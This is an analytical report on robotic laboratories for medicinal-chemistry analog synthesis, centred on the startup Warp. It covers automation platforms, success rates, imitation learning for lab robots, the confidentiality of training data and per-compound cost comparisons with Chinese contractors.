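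*Three privileged scaffolds, one pipeline* describes an automated system that avoids some of these problems by attaching the growing molecule to solid beads and pumping reagents past it. Wu and colleagues used it to make prexasertib, an experimental cancer drug, in six steps. The system ran unattended for 32 hours and gave a 65% yield, an average of 93% per step. It then made 23 variants without being reconfigured.

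That is an impressive result for a six-step route, and it suggests that robots can handle long syntheses if chemists perfect the route first. Perfecting the route makes sense for a core that hundreds of analogs will share, but much less so for one the team may abandon after two weeks.

### Recipes written as code

Cronin's machine, the Chemputer, consists of pumps, valves and reaction modules linked by tubing. Chemists write each synthesis in a programming language called XDL, as a series of operations such as adding, stirring, heating and filtering. A second file lists the machine's parts and how they connect. From the two files, the software determines which valves to open and which pumps to run. A laboratory with different hardware could therefore use the same XDL file, as long as its machine can do all the operations.

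Chemify opened its first commercial laboratory, called a Chemifarm, in June 2025. According to Cronin in Pharma Manufacturing, the software first checks that the ingredients are in stock, that the reaction is safe and that the company has validated it. An operator then loads a kit of ingredients, and the mixture passes through a series of automated stations. This description is the company's own and includes no success rate.

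AI can now write much of the code. In *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026) used language models to turn published procedures into XDL. The software checked each program for errors, compared it with the original text and simulated running it on the intended robot. Of 150 procedures, 142 passed all the checks. However, the simulation does not reproduce physical problems such as clogging, and the team ran only six syntheses on real machines.

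Published recipes are also often incomplete. The software extracted 717 procedures from ten papers and flagged 201 of them as lacking information needed to repeat the work. In a check of 39 procedures, it classified only about two-thirds correctly, so the true number could be quite different. A person or other software has to fill in what the original chemist left out before a robot can follow an incomplete recipe.

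In *Chemputer and chemputation*, a theoretical paper published in April 2026, Cronin compares his machine to a computer, which can run any program using a few basic instructions. The comparison works well for writing recipes. Unlike a computer, though, a chemistry machine can easily fail at a basic step, such as separating two liquids, so a drug company can't use the theory to predict what share of its analogs a Chemputer could deliver.

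### Standard blocks and short menus

Excelsior Sciences in New York has adapted the chemistry for automation. It builds molecules from standard blocks, much as peptide synthesizers build chains of amino acids. A chemical cap keeps one end of each block from reacting. The machine joins two blocks, purifies the product, removes the cap and adds the next block.

In Burke's original machine, each intermediate stuck to silica while solvent washed away the leftovers, and the machine then released the intermediate for the next reaction, according to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*. The same purification method could therefore work for many different molecules, whereas ordinary intermediates often need different methods.

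Excelsior's chief executive, Michael Foley, told Corona that the system needs only three or four general reactions and makes enough of each compound for up to 20 tests. The article, *Excelsior raises $95 million to rethink small-molecule chemistry for the AI era*, gives no count of the compounds the system made or failed to make.

The approach probably suits a company that designs its own drugs better than one that makes analogs for other companies. Excelsior can choose molecules that can be built from its blocks, but a contract laboratory's client has already chosen a lead, which may not divide neatly into standard blocks.

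The South San Francisco startup onepot uses ordinary medicinal chemistry but limits itself to seven reactions. *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work for onepot, describes a catalog of 3.4 billion compounds that the company expects it can make with these reactions from purchasable building blocks. By January 2026, customers had tested three of the reactions: amide coupling, Suzuki coupling and Buchwald-Hartwig amination, which attaches a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring. The other four were still in beta testing.

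Before offering a compound, onepot uses a machine-learning model to predict whether the reaction to make it will work. When a customer orders the compound, the company buys any missing building blocks and prepares a solution of each. A liquid-handling robot mixes the solutions, in a sealed box without air if necessary. The mixture is then heated, given a simple work-up and purified by chromatography, and a mass spectrometer checks the product. The company's AI system, Phil, designs and revises the procedures, which could help onepot add reactions faster.

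### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most useful test for judging a service like Warp's comes from Leiden University in the Netherlands, where McKenna, Šícho and colleagues adapted a commercial peptide synthesizer to make drug-like molecules (*Automated Parallel Synthesis Accelerates Virtual Screening Hit Discovery*, 2026). They attached most of the molecules to resin beads so the machine could wash away excess reagents after each reaction. Eight reaction types and 715 building blocks allowed 22.9 million possible compounds, each of which the machine could make within 32 hours.

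The team chose 100 compounds that software had predicted would bind to CCR2, a protein on immune cells. The machine successfully made 78 of them, where success meant producing at least half a milligram that was at least 80% pure and had the right molecular mass.

People prepared the solutions and loaded the beads, but the synthesis needed no intervention after it started. Purification was only semi-automated.

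Most of the failures seem to have been chemical. Some amines were too unreactive for their assigned reactions, and some pairs of building blocks were incompatible. Better robot arms wouldn't have fixed these problems. A chemist might have rescued some of the 22 by changing the conditions, or predicted the trouble and chosen other building blocks.

The Leiden team also did a small amount of lead optimization. It made 22 analogs of one hit in rounds that each took two to three hours of synthesis, and 11 analogs of another hit in five hours. The best analogs bound four and six times as strongly as the original hits. The synthesis times exclude purification and testing, but even with those steps, a team could plausibly fit several rounds into the weeks that one round normally takes.

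The trial also shows that an impure sample can make a good compound look weak. The best analog of the second hit first appeared to bind only slightly better than the hit, at 4.8 micromolar compared with 6.0 (lower is stronger). A purer batch measured 1.0. With only the first measurement, a team could easily have dropped the compound.

In *Binding‐Site Purification of Actives (B‐SPA) Enables Efficient Large‐Scale Progression of Fragment Hits*, Grosjean, Aimon and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale with a cheap pipetting robot. They tried to make 1,876 compounds, by routes of up to five steps, and detected the expected product in 1,108 of the mixtures, or 59%. The synthesis took two weeks. They estimated that one chemist would have needed about 25 years to make the compounds individually, but noted that ordinary shortcuts would cut this a great deal.

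This success rate isn't comparable with Leiden's because the team didn't purify the products. A mixture counted as a success if the expected mass showed up in it, even if it also contained a lot of other material. The team could use crude mixtures because it soaked protein crystals in them and used X-rays to see what had bound. Most drug tests need cleaner samples. The robot saved time almost entirely by skipping work-ups and purification, steps that a contract laboratory usually can't omit.

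In a 2026 project on the nerve-cell protein NCS-1, researchers attempted to make 454 compounds based on five cores. *A resource-efficient structure-based workflow for fragment progression enables parallel hit discovery* reports the expected product in 252 of them, or 56%. Results depended heavily on the starting core, with 15 of 16 attempts working for one and all 14 failing for another. A robotic laboratory with a good average success rate could therefore still be useless to a client whose compounds need a difficult core.

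In *Chemical programming of kinase inhibitors in a modular chemputer-based system*, Badmos, Pirvan and colleagues (2026) also used the Chemputer to make possible treatments for colorectal cancer by a substitution reaction and a Suzuki coupling. They tested the compounds in fruit flies that had a version of one patient's tumor, used the results to choose new analogs, and found two that also slowed the growth of mouse tumor tissue.

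The two reactions took 15 and 12 hours, so a machine running both in a single reactor would need 27 hours for each two-step compound and could finish about six a week at most. A laboratory would need many reactors to make hundreds of analogs this way. Chemify (2026) presents this study, the theoretical paper and the work on published recipes as validation of its technology. These studies show that the machine can do useful chemistry, but they cover too few reactions to establish that it can do most of what drug companies need.

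onepot gives the best information on delivery times, though all of it comes from the company. Its fastest order, of 30 compounds, took five business days from start to shipment. Its first order, of 50 compounds, took 12, but the synthesis itself needed only one or two days. The rest of the time went on waiting for suppliers. Another order, of 52 compounds, took nine business days even though many conditions had to change and some of the work required keeping air out.

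*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) gives onepot's average success rates as 50% to 88%, depending on the reaction. Tyrin and colleagues also checked the structures of 24 products with nuclear magnetic resonance, and all 24 were consistent with the intended compounds. This is reassuring because the routine mass check can't distinguish between molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The routine purity check can also miss impurities. It measured one sample as 100% pure, but nuclear magnetic resonance showed about 95%.

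None of these accounts appears to report how often someone had to unblock a needle, replace a vial or restart a run. That number matters a lot to a laboratory that hopes to operate overnight without staff because, as O'Shei points out, calling someone in whenever a synthesis fails or a vessel gets dirty quickly reduces profit.

### Why long routes fail

A success rate that sounds high for one reaction can be poor for a whole route. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all four work is:

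0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

If each step works 90% of the time, about a third of attempts to make a four-step compound fail. With six steps, roughly the average for a new compound, 53% succeed. To make 90% of four-step compounds, a laboratory needs each step to work more than 97% of the time.

This calculation covers whether each step gives enough product to continue, but not how much material is lost along the way. If four steps all work but each has a 60% yield, only 13% of the original material is left, so the laboratory has to start with about eight times as much as it would if nothing were lost.

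The results from Grosjean and colleagues show both the general pattern and an exception to it:

| Type of route | Compounds attempted | Expected product detected |
|---|---|---|
| One or two steps, first batch | 58 | 83% |
| One or two steps, second batch | 58 | 69% |
| One or two steps, third batch | 64 | 97% |
| Longer route, first batch | 512 | 39% |
| Longer route, second batch | 1,024 | 59% |
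| Longer route, third batch | 160 | 78% |

The longer routes generally did worse, but the last batch had the most complex route and still reached 78%. That route joined the products of two separate two-step routes. If joining them took one more reaction, the success rate averaged about 95% per step. The choice of reactions can evidently matter more than the number of steps. Splitting a route into branches also helps, because a failure in one branch doesn't waste the material in the other.

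A robot can recover from some failures if it detects them. Suppose a step fails 10% of the time because of random mechanical faults, and the robot detects each failure and repeats the step once with fresh material. The step then works 99% of the time, and a four-step route works 96% of the time. Repeating a step doesn't help if the chemistry was wrong, which seems to have caused most of the failures at Leiden. The robot then needs different conditions or a different route, and AI that can interpret failed reactions could be most useful for finding them.

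To detect a failure, a robot needs sensors and analysis between steps. The Chemputer can already do some of this. In *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines*, the robot determined when reactions had finished, measured the yield and purified the products by chromatography. The molecules weren't drug candidates, but a drug laboratory would need the same abilities.

### Solids, air and purification

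Robots handle liquids much better than solids. Powders clump, cling to plastic or flow all at once, and a laboratory that makes analogs may use hundreds of different powders. Chemspeed advertises equipment that weighs solids from micrograms to grams. But Tyrin, McKenna, Grosjean and their colleagues all used building blocks that were already dissolved when the robot mixed them. This works well unless a building block won't dissolve. Grosjean's team used one solvent, dimethylacetamide, throughout and ran every reaction at room temperature. This simplified the robot's job but ruled out many other reactions.

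Thick liquids are also hard to measure out. A pipette set up for a thin solvent may draw up too little of a syrupy one, and some of it will stay in the tip. Robots can compensate by moving more slowly or weighing what they deliver, but somebody has to find the right settings for each liquid. In a machine with fixed tubing, solids that form during a reaction can also block lines and filters. A chemist would notice that the mixture had turned to sludge and add solvent, but a robot needs a camera or a pressure sensor to detect the problem, and instructions for what to do next.

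Air-sensitive reagents are less of an obstacle than they used to be. onepot sets up some reactions in a sealed box, and the Chemputer's Suzuki recipe includes bubbling nitrogen through the mixture before heating it. But such equipment costs money and slows the work, and a small leak can ruin a whole plate of reactions. Badmos and colleagues say their machine would also handle poorly any reactions that must be stopped at a precise moment, use unusual solvents or need very tight temperature control.

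The steps after a reaction can be harder to automate than the reaction itself. In that study's recipe, the chemist filters the mixture after the Suzuki coupling, adds water and separates the two layers, then washes the product four times with sodium hydroxide solution and three times with salt water. Each wash requires another separation, making eight in all. If a machine performs each one correctly 99% of the time, it gets all eight right in only 92% of runs. The liquids also sometimes form an emulsion, which leaves no clear boundary for the machine to detect.

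Many automated laboratories avoid most of the washing by sending the crude mixture straight to chromatography. This works for a wide range of compounds, but it can create a queue. The Leiden team's standard purification takes 18 minutes per compound, so 100 compounds would occupy one instrument for 30 hours, nearly as long as the slowest synthesis. Unless a laboratory buys more instruments, a faster synthesis robot may not deliver compounds much sooner.

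Attaching molecules to beads makes purification easier, but the resin used at Leiden normally leaves an amide group on the molecule where the bead was attached. This is a serious problem for a client whose lead compound has no such group and no room for one, though it doesn't matter much to researchers who are looking for any molecule that binds.

Chemists can also end up testing whatever is easiest to make. Badmos and colleagues abandoned an early compound because it was hard to synthesize, even though it had helped some of their flies survive, and switched to more manageable chemical groups. They found better compounds afterward, so the switch did no obvious harm. The startup b12 Labs, which sells synthesis of difficult molecules, says in Y Combinator's *b12 Labs* that teams often test "an easier cousin" of the molecule they wanted. The claim helps sell its service, but it is plausible,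 especially if a robotic service is cheap for easy compounds and unavailable for hard ones.

### How much of lead optimization can robots do?

Robots can probably make between a third and 60% of the analogs in a typical lead-optimization program today, if chemists supply the core and the building blocks are available. This is a rough estimate based on two numbers.

The first is the share of analogs whose last reaction a robot can attempt. Amide and Suzuki couplings make up more than half of the reactions in drug discovery. Adding the other reactions on the Leiden and onepot menus might raise the share to 60–75%, but this is a guess because nobody seems to have counted final steps separately. The second is the success rate, which is probably 60–80% for purified compounds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 36–60%.

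Robots can probably complete fewer than one in five syntheses from purchased chemicals to purified analogs without a chemist. If 70% of all reactions suit a robot, and the reactions in a route are independent, the chance that all six reactions in an average route suit one is 12%, before accounting for failed reactions. Real routes aren't random collections of reactions, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but the early steps that build an unusual core are often the least standard.

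The difference between the two estimates matters less than it might seem, because chemists can make the core once and use it for many analogs. In the earlier example, 15 Suzuki couplings followed by 300 amide couplings would give 300 analogs. If a robot succeeds in 80% of each type of reaction, it makes 12 of the 15 Suzuki products, attempts 240 amide couplings with them and delivers 192 analogs. If a skilled chemist then spends a few days making the three missing Suzuki products by hand, the robot can attempt the other 60 analogs and deliver 48 of them, bringing the total to 240.

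A laboratory with a few good chemists and many robots could therefore do much more than robots alone. It would also need far fewer chemists than a traditional laboratory, at least for programs like this example. Programs that keep changing the core would benefit less.

The estimate is uncertain. In each trial, the researchers chose compounds that suited their machine, which a contract laboratory can't always do, and the count of common reactions is more than a decade old. But AI systems are now developing new procedures in automated laboratories, so the number of reactions robots can run could grow quickly.

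In a fairer test, a robotic laboratory would attempt several hundred analogs from recent drug programs, including the difficult ones. No laboratory appears to have published such a trial. Warp could produce similar evidence from its first client projects by recording which analogs the robots made, which its chemists had to finish, and which nobody could make.

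## How would Warp train its robots and its AI models?

Warp plans to train robots on recordings of its chemists at work, and to train AI models on the results of its experiments. Either effort could succeed without the other, because handling vials and predicting whether a reaction will work are separate problems. Robots can already learn simple laboratory movements from people, but the published success rates are too low for unattended work. Chemistry models improve with more data, but much of Warp's data would come from clients who expect it to stay confidential.

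### What Warp has disclosed

Stanciuc reports that Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves during experiments. Ramesh describes scientists working on customer projects while they help develop the automation, so many of the recordings will probably come from work on clients' compounds. Paluri's experience with computer vision should help with this training.

Kumar describes the founders' ambition as a loop in which experimental data trains better AI, better AI makes the laboratories more capable, and scientists can then test more ideas. Other companies are making a similar bet. Lila Sciences expects leadership in scientific AI to depend on who owns the largest automated laboratory, according to The Star's *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025).

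Warp doesn't appear to have disclosed how many hours it has recorded, what kind of models it will train, or how often a robot has completed any task.

### From a chemist's hands to a robot arm

Training a robot to reproduce actions recorded from people is called imitation learning. Suppose Warp wants a robot to unscrew the cap of a vial. The process would go roughly like this:

1. A chemist opens many vials. The cameras record the hands and the vials, and the gloves record how hard the fingers press.
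2. Software estimates the position of the hands in each video frame and converts their movements into movements the robot can make. A human hand has more than 20 joints and a simple gripper has one, so the robot may have to hold the vial differently.
3. Engineers train a model, called a policy, that takes in what the robot's cameras and sensors detect and outputs the next small movement.
4. The robot carries out that movement, takes in the new scene and repeats the process, often many times a second.

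In the simplest version, training adjusts the policy to make this error as small as possible:

error = average of (policy's movement − recorded movement)²

A policy that closely matches the recorded movements can still fail at the task. A skilled chemist rarely misses the cap by a centimeter, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a miss. If the robot drifts that far, its cameras capture a scene unlike those in its training data, and it tends to make a worse movement and drift further. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of movements, so a task twice as long can accumulate four times the error. Engineers often take control when the robot goes astray and add their corrections to the training data.

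Many researchers avoid the conversion in step 2 by having a person steer the robot by remote control, so the recordings already contain robot movements. In 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to teach a pair of inexpensive robot arms tasks such as inserting a battery, with success rates of 80% to 90%. Each task took about 50 demonstrations, or roughly ten minutes of recording.

Warp's recordings will be harder to learn from, but a chemist in gloves can work at close to normal speed and make a compound that a client wants. Steering a robot through the same synthesis would take much longer. Warp may need both methods, using the gloves to collect most of the data and remote control to collect corrections.

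Touch data could help because fingers often hide the object they are holding. A chemist can feel when a cap has gone on crooked, a needle has passed through a rubber seal, or a glass joint has stuck, while a camera may show almost nothing. However, the robot needs its own touch sensors. Without them, it could learn from the glove recordings how hard people usually squeeze a vial, but it couldn't tell whether it was squeezing a particular vial too hard.

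Cheaper sensors can sometimes replace touch. *Robotic System for Chemical Experiment Automation with Dual Demonstration* (2025) describes automating precise pouring with weight sensors attached to cups. The value of Warp's gloves is plausible but unproven, because the company has not yet published a comparison of robots trained with and without the glove data.

### Copying people or programming machines

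In a conventional workcell, engineers specify the robot's movements instead of having the robot learn them. *MATTERIX* (2026) describes a robot that picks up a beaker, pours water into another and returns to its starting position. The researchers divided the job into a fixed sequence of stages, tuned the controls by hand in a simulated laboratory, and ran the sequence on a real robot.

A program like this repeats the same steps every time, and if it fails, an engineer can usually find the step that went wrong. But someone has to write and tune it, and often has to do both again for new equipment. A learned policy might handle a beaker that has moved or an unfamiliar cap, but its failures are harder to predict and explain.

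Laboratories can also combine the two approaches or change the bench to suit the robot. The 2025 dual-demonstration system learns both how to move its gripper and how to operate jigs, which hold equipment in place. The researchers chose jigs partly because a single robot has trouble doing experiments alone. A one-armed robot needs something to steady a flask while it works, whereas a person would use their other hand.

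Warp therefore has little reason to train its robots to imitate everything its chemists do. A pipetting machine measures 50 microliters better than a robot copying a person's hand would. Imitation seems more useful for moving samples between instruments, or for awkward jobs such as scraping a sticky solid out of a vial.

Recordings of a chemist's movements also leave out the reasons for them. If a chemist adds solvent because a mixture has turned to sludge, the robot may learn how to add solvent but not when. Warp could link each recording to the chemist's notes and later measurements, but chemists would have to write down decisions they normally make without comment.

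### How reliable are learned movements?

*Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026) compares several ways of controlling a robot that handles test tubes. Replaying a recorded movement failed in every trial. Two policies that used simpler combinations of vision and language models succeeded in 20.0% and 36.6% of trials, while the paper's own design succeeded in about 86.6%.

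The failure of playback shows why the robot has to respond to what it sees instead of repeating a path. The gap between the policies suggests Warp can gain a lot from better models, even without more recordings. But the percentages are consistent with only 30 trials per policy, with 26 successes for the best one. If so, the best policy's true success rate could plausibly be between 70% and 95%.

Even an 86.6% success rate is low for a laboratory. If making a compound took ten such movements and nobody corrected the failures, the robot would complete all ten in 24% of attempts. It would need to succeed at each movement about 99% of the time to complete all ten in 90% of attempts. Retrying would help if the robot missed a grasp, but not if it dropped the tube.

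Researchers are still testing learned control on basic movements. *LabDex* (2026), a benchmark released in August, includes returning a test tube to its rack, pouring water into a round-bottom flask, stirring with a glass rod and pressing the button on a heater. A new chemistry student would find these tasks easy, but a full synthesis consists largely of movements like them.

*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) tests three simulated tasks: lifting an object, moving it, and inserting a vial into a rack. Chemists prefer to grasp containers from the side, but robots in other settings usually grasp from above. The side grasp brings the robot's arm close to its joint limits, which makes the task harder.

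*Pipette* (2026) has 12 simulated tasks, including handling samples, opening and closing equipment lids, and placing instruments. It trained three robot-control models, including the one from the Stanford battery experiment, first on raw demonstrations and then on demonstrations extended by simulation. Simulation is attractive because real demonstrations are expensive, but it is less convincing as a test because it omits any effect that nobody has programmed, such as solvent making a vial slippery.

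Companies may be ahead of these benchmarks. Medra, a San Francisco startup, uses general-purpose arms with cameras and nine sensors to operate ordinary instruments such as centrifuges and incubators, according to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*. Its founder was proud that one robot had learned to open and close a glass door easily, which suggests that ordinary laboratory movements are still hard for robots. Medra's laboratory does biology, so its results may not carry over to the sticky reaction mixtures and corrosive reagents in chemical synthesis.

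Warp could record 11,500 hours of video in a year if ten chemists each spent five hours a day at the bench for 230 days. The developers of π0, one of the models tested in *Pipette*, trained its first version on a little over 10,000 hours of robot data. An hour of Warp's video would be less useful than an hour of robot data, because much of the video would show people waiting or writing, and all of it would show human hands.

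The recordings would also show routine tasks far more often than rare problems. If each of the ten chemists opens 20 vials a day, Warp would record 46,000 vial openings in a year, but it might record only a few dozen cases of two liquids failing to separate. The robots would therefore probably learn routine handling well before they learned to deal with the rare problems that force a laboratory to call someone in at night.

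### What models could learn from the experiments

For each analog, a laboratory like Warp's would produce reaction data (starting materials, reagents, temperature, time, yield and purity) and assay data (how the finished compound performs in biological and other tests).

Warp could train one model to predict the yield of a proposed reaction, and use it to choose conditions or skip reactions likely to fail. Another model could predict the properties of an analog before anyone makes it. Even imperfect predictions could save work. If chemists could avoid half the reactions that would have failed, they would waste fewer building blocks and less time.

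Records of failed reactions are particularly valuable for training because chemists seldom publish them. A model trained only on successes tends to overestimate how often reactions will work. In 2022, chemists led by Frank Glorius at the University of Münster tested the effects of such gaps in the data and concluded that negative results were essential to useful predictions. An automated laboratory can record every failure at little extra cost, along with details that people often leave out, such as how long a mixture stood before purification.

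The record has to be accurate, though. Nexithon Technologies warns that a model trained on sloppy experiments will learn unreliable chemistry. For example, if a robot adds too little of a thick liquid and the error goes undetected, the reaction may fail. The model may then learn that the two molecules don't react, even though very little of one was present.

### Does AI lag in chemistry because it lacks data?

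Weil attributes AI's slower progress in drug research to a lack of experimental data, telling Bloomberg that "the models need to see that data." Studies of yield prediction mostly support him, but also show that the amount of data matters less than what it covers.

In 2018, Abigail Doyle's group at Princeton and chemists at Merck published results from about 4,000 variations of one carbon-nitrogen coupling. A model trained on roughly 100 of the reactions explained 59% of the variation in the yields of the others. With 400 reactions it explained 77%, and with 2,800 it explained 92%. The first few hundred reactions gave most of the benefit.

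Those tests used new combinations of ingredients from the model's training data. When the reactions contained additives that weren't in that data, the model explained only about 55% to 80% of the variation. Other researchers then replaced the chemical descriptions of the ingredients with random numbers and got nearly the same accuracy on the original test. The model had evidently learned which ingredients did well or badly in this experiment, which helps predict results for untested combinations of the same ingredients but is much less useful for a new drug project.

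Models trained on ordinary reactions have predicted yields less accurately. IBM researchers trained one on hundreds of thousands of reactions from US patents, and it explained less than 20% of the variation in yield. Its task was harder because patents cover far more kinds of chemistry than the Princeton experiment, but patents also leave out conditions and failures. AstraZeneca's laboratory notebooks should be closer to what Warp would collect. Researchers tried to predict yields for 781 carbon-nitrogen couplings from those notebooks, and none of their models did well.

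Chemists at Roche reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023. Their models predicted published carbon-nitrogen couplings well when the test reactions resembled the training data, but did badly on a new set of experiments, even simple ones. The chemists blamed the data more than the algorithms and called for experiments with a wider range of reagents, which is close to Weil's argument. Their results also imply that Warp could run 100,000 similar amide couplings and still have a model that predicts poorly for an unusual amine.

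In a European project called MELLODDY, ten drugmakers trained shared models to predict compounds' properties, using more than 2.6 billion measurements of more than 21 million compounds. Every company's predictions improved, though each further increase in data helped less. Predictions of safety and of how the body processes a compound improved most.

Nexithon Technologies points out that a model trained on one client's molecules may not transfer to another's. Potency depends on each project's target, while all drugs encounter the same liver enzymes and heart channels, so for Warp this problem is probably most serious for potency and least serious for properties such as solubility.

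Warp would have much less assay data of its own than MELLODDY. If it made 10,000 analogs a year and ran six tests on each, it would collect 60,000 measurements a year, about one for every 43,000 in MELLODDY. Warp's advantage would have to come from recording how each compound was made and measuring them all the same way.

WuXi makes so many compounds that it could collect far more reaction data than Warp if its contracts allowed it. Warp therefore can't rely on running more experiments to stay ahead. Detailed recordings and permission to use them might be harder for a competitor to match.

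A model can also benefit from a laboratory without training on its results. In the Gemini 4 project with Molecule.one, the AI could propose an idea, see the result of an experiment and revise the idea. AI may therefore struggle with chemistry partly because its access to experiments is slow and partly because it lacks training data. Faster access would help a client even if Warp learned nothing it could use for the next one.

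Clients' orders are also imperfect training data, because clients mostly want the analogs most likely to become drugs, not the most informative ones. Warp could run some of its own experiments when its machines would otherwise be idle. It would have to pay for them, but it could choose informative reactions and would own all the results.

### Who may train on a client's results?

Warp has promised that clients will keep control of their drug programs, but its launch coverage leaves open whether Warp may train on their results, keep the data after a project ends, or use the resulting model to serve a client's competitors. A client could own its compounds and direct the work on them while Warp kept a copy of the reaction records.

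Under long-standing contract practice, the client normally owns its compounds and results, and the contractor often keeps the rights to general improvements in its methods. A model trained on client reactions blurs that division because it improves the contractor's methods using the client's results.

The wording can also depend on whose standard contract the parties use. Cyprotex (2026), a contract laboratory, excludes the client's own terms in its standard conditions for discovery services. A large drugmaker can usually negotiate different terms, but a small biotech company in a hurry may sign without negotiating, so Warp's standard terms could matter a good deal to its first clients.

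Recordings of movements should raise the fewest confidentiality problems. A video of someone opening a vial reveals almost nothing about the molecule inside if Warp removes any labels, screens or speech that identify the project. Warp could therefore improve its robots even if every client refused to let it train models on chemical results.

Reaction data is more sensitive. Warp could keep the conditions and the outcome, and discard the client's structure except for the few atoms around the new bond. That would hide most of the molecule, but also the cause of many failures, such as a second reactive group on the other side of the molecule. Converting structures into a numerical code isn't safe, because in 2020 Bayer researchers reconstructed up to 69% of the molecules in a test set from one common type of code.

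Assay data is the most sensitive because it shows which changes made a compound better, even with the client's name removed. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that lets an AI provider use its equipment-failure records. Even after the provider removes names and serial numbers, its system can learn which warning signs the manufacturer has discovered and which repairs work. For a drug company, the equivalent would be knowing that a certain ring makes a class of compounds last longer in the blood.

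A finished model can leak some of its training data too. Krüger and colleagues showed in 2025 that an outsider with access to a model that predicts molecular properties can sometimes tell whether a particular molecule was in its training set. A rival who suspected that someone else was working on a certain compound could use this to check, but would have trouble discovering a compound it had never thought of.

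Drugmakers have used federated training to try to get the benefits of shared data without exchanging it. A central server sends a model to each company, which trains it on data that stays on the company's own computers. The server then combines the changes from all the companies and sends back the improved model. In the MELLODDY project, the companies shared the general part of the model but kept private the part that predicted the results of their own assays.

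Federated training would be less useful to Warp's clients than it was to MELLODDY's members. It hides data from the organization running the server, but Warp already has the data because it makes and measures the compounds. Federated training could still help if Warp gave each client its results at the end of a project and deleted its own copies. Clients could then decide later whether to join the training.

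Confidential computing has a similar limit. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a system from the Canadian AI company Cohere that hides data from Cohere itself while a model processes it. A client could use something like this to discuss designs with Warp's AI in private, but Warp would still have to see the structure of any compound it made. The system also doesn't cover model training.

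Warp could instead offer clients something in return for their data. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, launched in September 2025, gives small biotech companies access to Lilly's prediction models in exchange for helping to train them through a federated system. Warp could give better predictions or a lower price to clients who let it learn from their reactions, and train a separate model for any client who refused. It could also wait until a client's patent application is public before using the structures. This would protect them when secrecy matters most, but the training data would be at least a year or two old.

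## Could a US robotic lab match Chinese prices?

A US robotic lab could plausibly match today's Chinese prices for ordinary analogs, but it would have to attempt several thousand compounds a year with very few people. Matching Chinese contractors that also use robots would be harder. Warp hasn't published a price, so any comparison has to use other laboratories' prices and assumptions about the robots.

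### What clients pay now

Contractors negotiate most FTE rates in private. The clearest public comparison is still the one from 2015, in which an American process chemist cost more than twice as much as a Chinese one and more than four times as much as an Indian one. Newer figures cover wages or other kinds of drug work:

- Fluegel and Corvino, in *The Empire of Wuxi*, write that skilled Chinese staff often cost half as much as Western ones or less, and that Indian salaries are about half of Chinese ones.
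- Boston Consulting Group found Indian pharmaceutical services 20% cheaper than Chinese ones, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Indian CDMOs on the rise as they boost their global competitiveness*.
- Frost & Sullivan's *Independent Market Assessment of the Global and Indian CRDMO Market* (2024) compares manufacturing costs. If the US cost is 100, Asia-Pacific's is 50 and India's is 40. The Indian contractor Sai Life Sciences publishes the assessment on its website and gains from that conclusion.
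- The investment firm Wellington Management puts preclinical and clinical testing costs in China at about 70% of US levels, and research spending per employee at about a quarter.

Contractors' prices still seem to differ less between countries than chemists' pay does. A Chinese chemist probably costs a client about half as much as an American one. Indian chemists may be cheaper than Chinese ones by a smaller margin than in the 2015 rates.

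Prices per compound are more useful than yearly rates because they also reflect how much each laboratory gets done. In 2024 XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines robots with human chemists, advertised compounds needing three to six synthesis steps for $2,000 each, with a minimum order of 20.

A medicinal chemistry service at the University of Tennessee Health Science Center charges $3,940 plus materials for a five-step synthesis of half a gram to a gram, according to an example in UTHSC's *Price List*. Lead optimization usually needs much less of each compound, and the same five steps would cost $2,985 at the center's rates for smaller amounts.

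Easy compounds are far cheaper. Chemspace, a marketplace for research chemicals, has offered 200 compounds from Enamine's made-to-order catalog for $35,000, including the computer screening to choose them. It promises a success rate of at least 80%, or 160 compounds, which works out to about $219 each. This was a limited offer, so the price may not cover the full cost.

A rough estimate from WuXi's accounts puts its average price at about $1,800 per compound. The estimate doubles discovery chemistry revenue of perhaps RMB2.7 billion for the first half of 2026, then divides by the 440,000 compounds WuXi delivered in a year. The revenue may include other services, and the average covers both very easy and very hard molecules.

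| Service | Approximate price per delivered compound |
|---|---|
| Easy catalog compounds, promotional package | $219 |
| WuXi discovery chemistry, estimated average | $1,800 |
| Chinese fixed price, three to six steps | $2,000 |
| US university service, five steps, small amount | $2,985 plus materials |

Warp co-founder Solomon Reisberg has described the premium that small US contractors charge over foreign ones, according to Nexithon Technologies, but no figure from him appears to be public. At the prices above, a five-step compound made in the US costs about 50% more than one made in China, before materials. A commercial contractor may well charge more than a university, and the 2015 rates imply a premium of over 100%.

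Delivery times also differ. Chemspace quotes 20 business days for its 200 compounds. The US robotic startup onepot reports a median of just under ten, also for fairly easy chemistry. Custom work commonly takes two to four weeks per compound, much of it spent waiting for building blocks or for a chemist to become free. A robotic lab could shorten the wait for a chemist, but it would still need to wait for building blocks.

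### The cost of one delivered compound

A laboratory's cost per compound depends on what it spends in a year and how many usable compounds come out:

cost per delivered compound = (labor + equipment + materials + overhead) ÷ (compounds attempted × success rate)

To apply this to an overseas team, suppose each chemist attempts 100 compounds a year. That roughly matches ChemPartner's *Integrated discovery chemistry, from target to IND*, in which the Chinese contractor advertises at least 12 reactions per chemist per week. At 12 a week, a chemist would run 552 reactions in 46 weeks, enough for 92 compounds at six reactions each.

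The table compares ten such chemists with a US robotic lab that employs eight people, including chemists who make cores and rescue failed reactions. Figures marked A are assumptions, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Yearly figure | Overseas manual team | US robotic lab |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | $400,000 (A) | $2,000,000 (A) |
| Equipment | $100,000 (A) | $1,500,000 (A) |
| Overhead | $300,000, including profit (A) | $1,000,000, without profit (A) |
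| Materials per compound attempted | $200 (A) | $200 (A) |
| Success rate | 80% (A) | 70% (A) |
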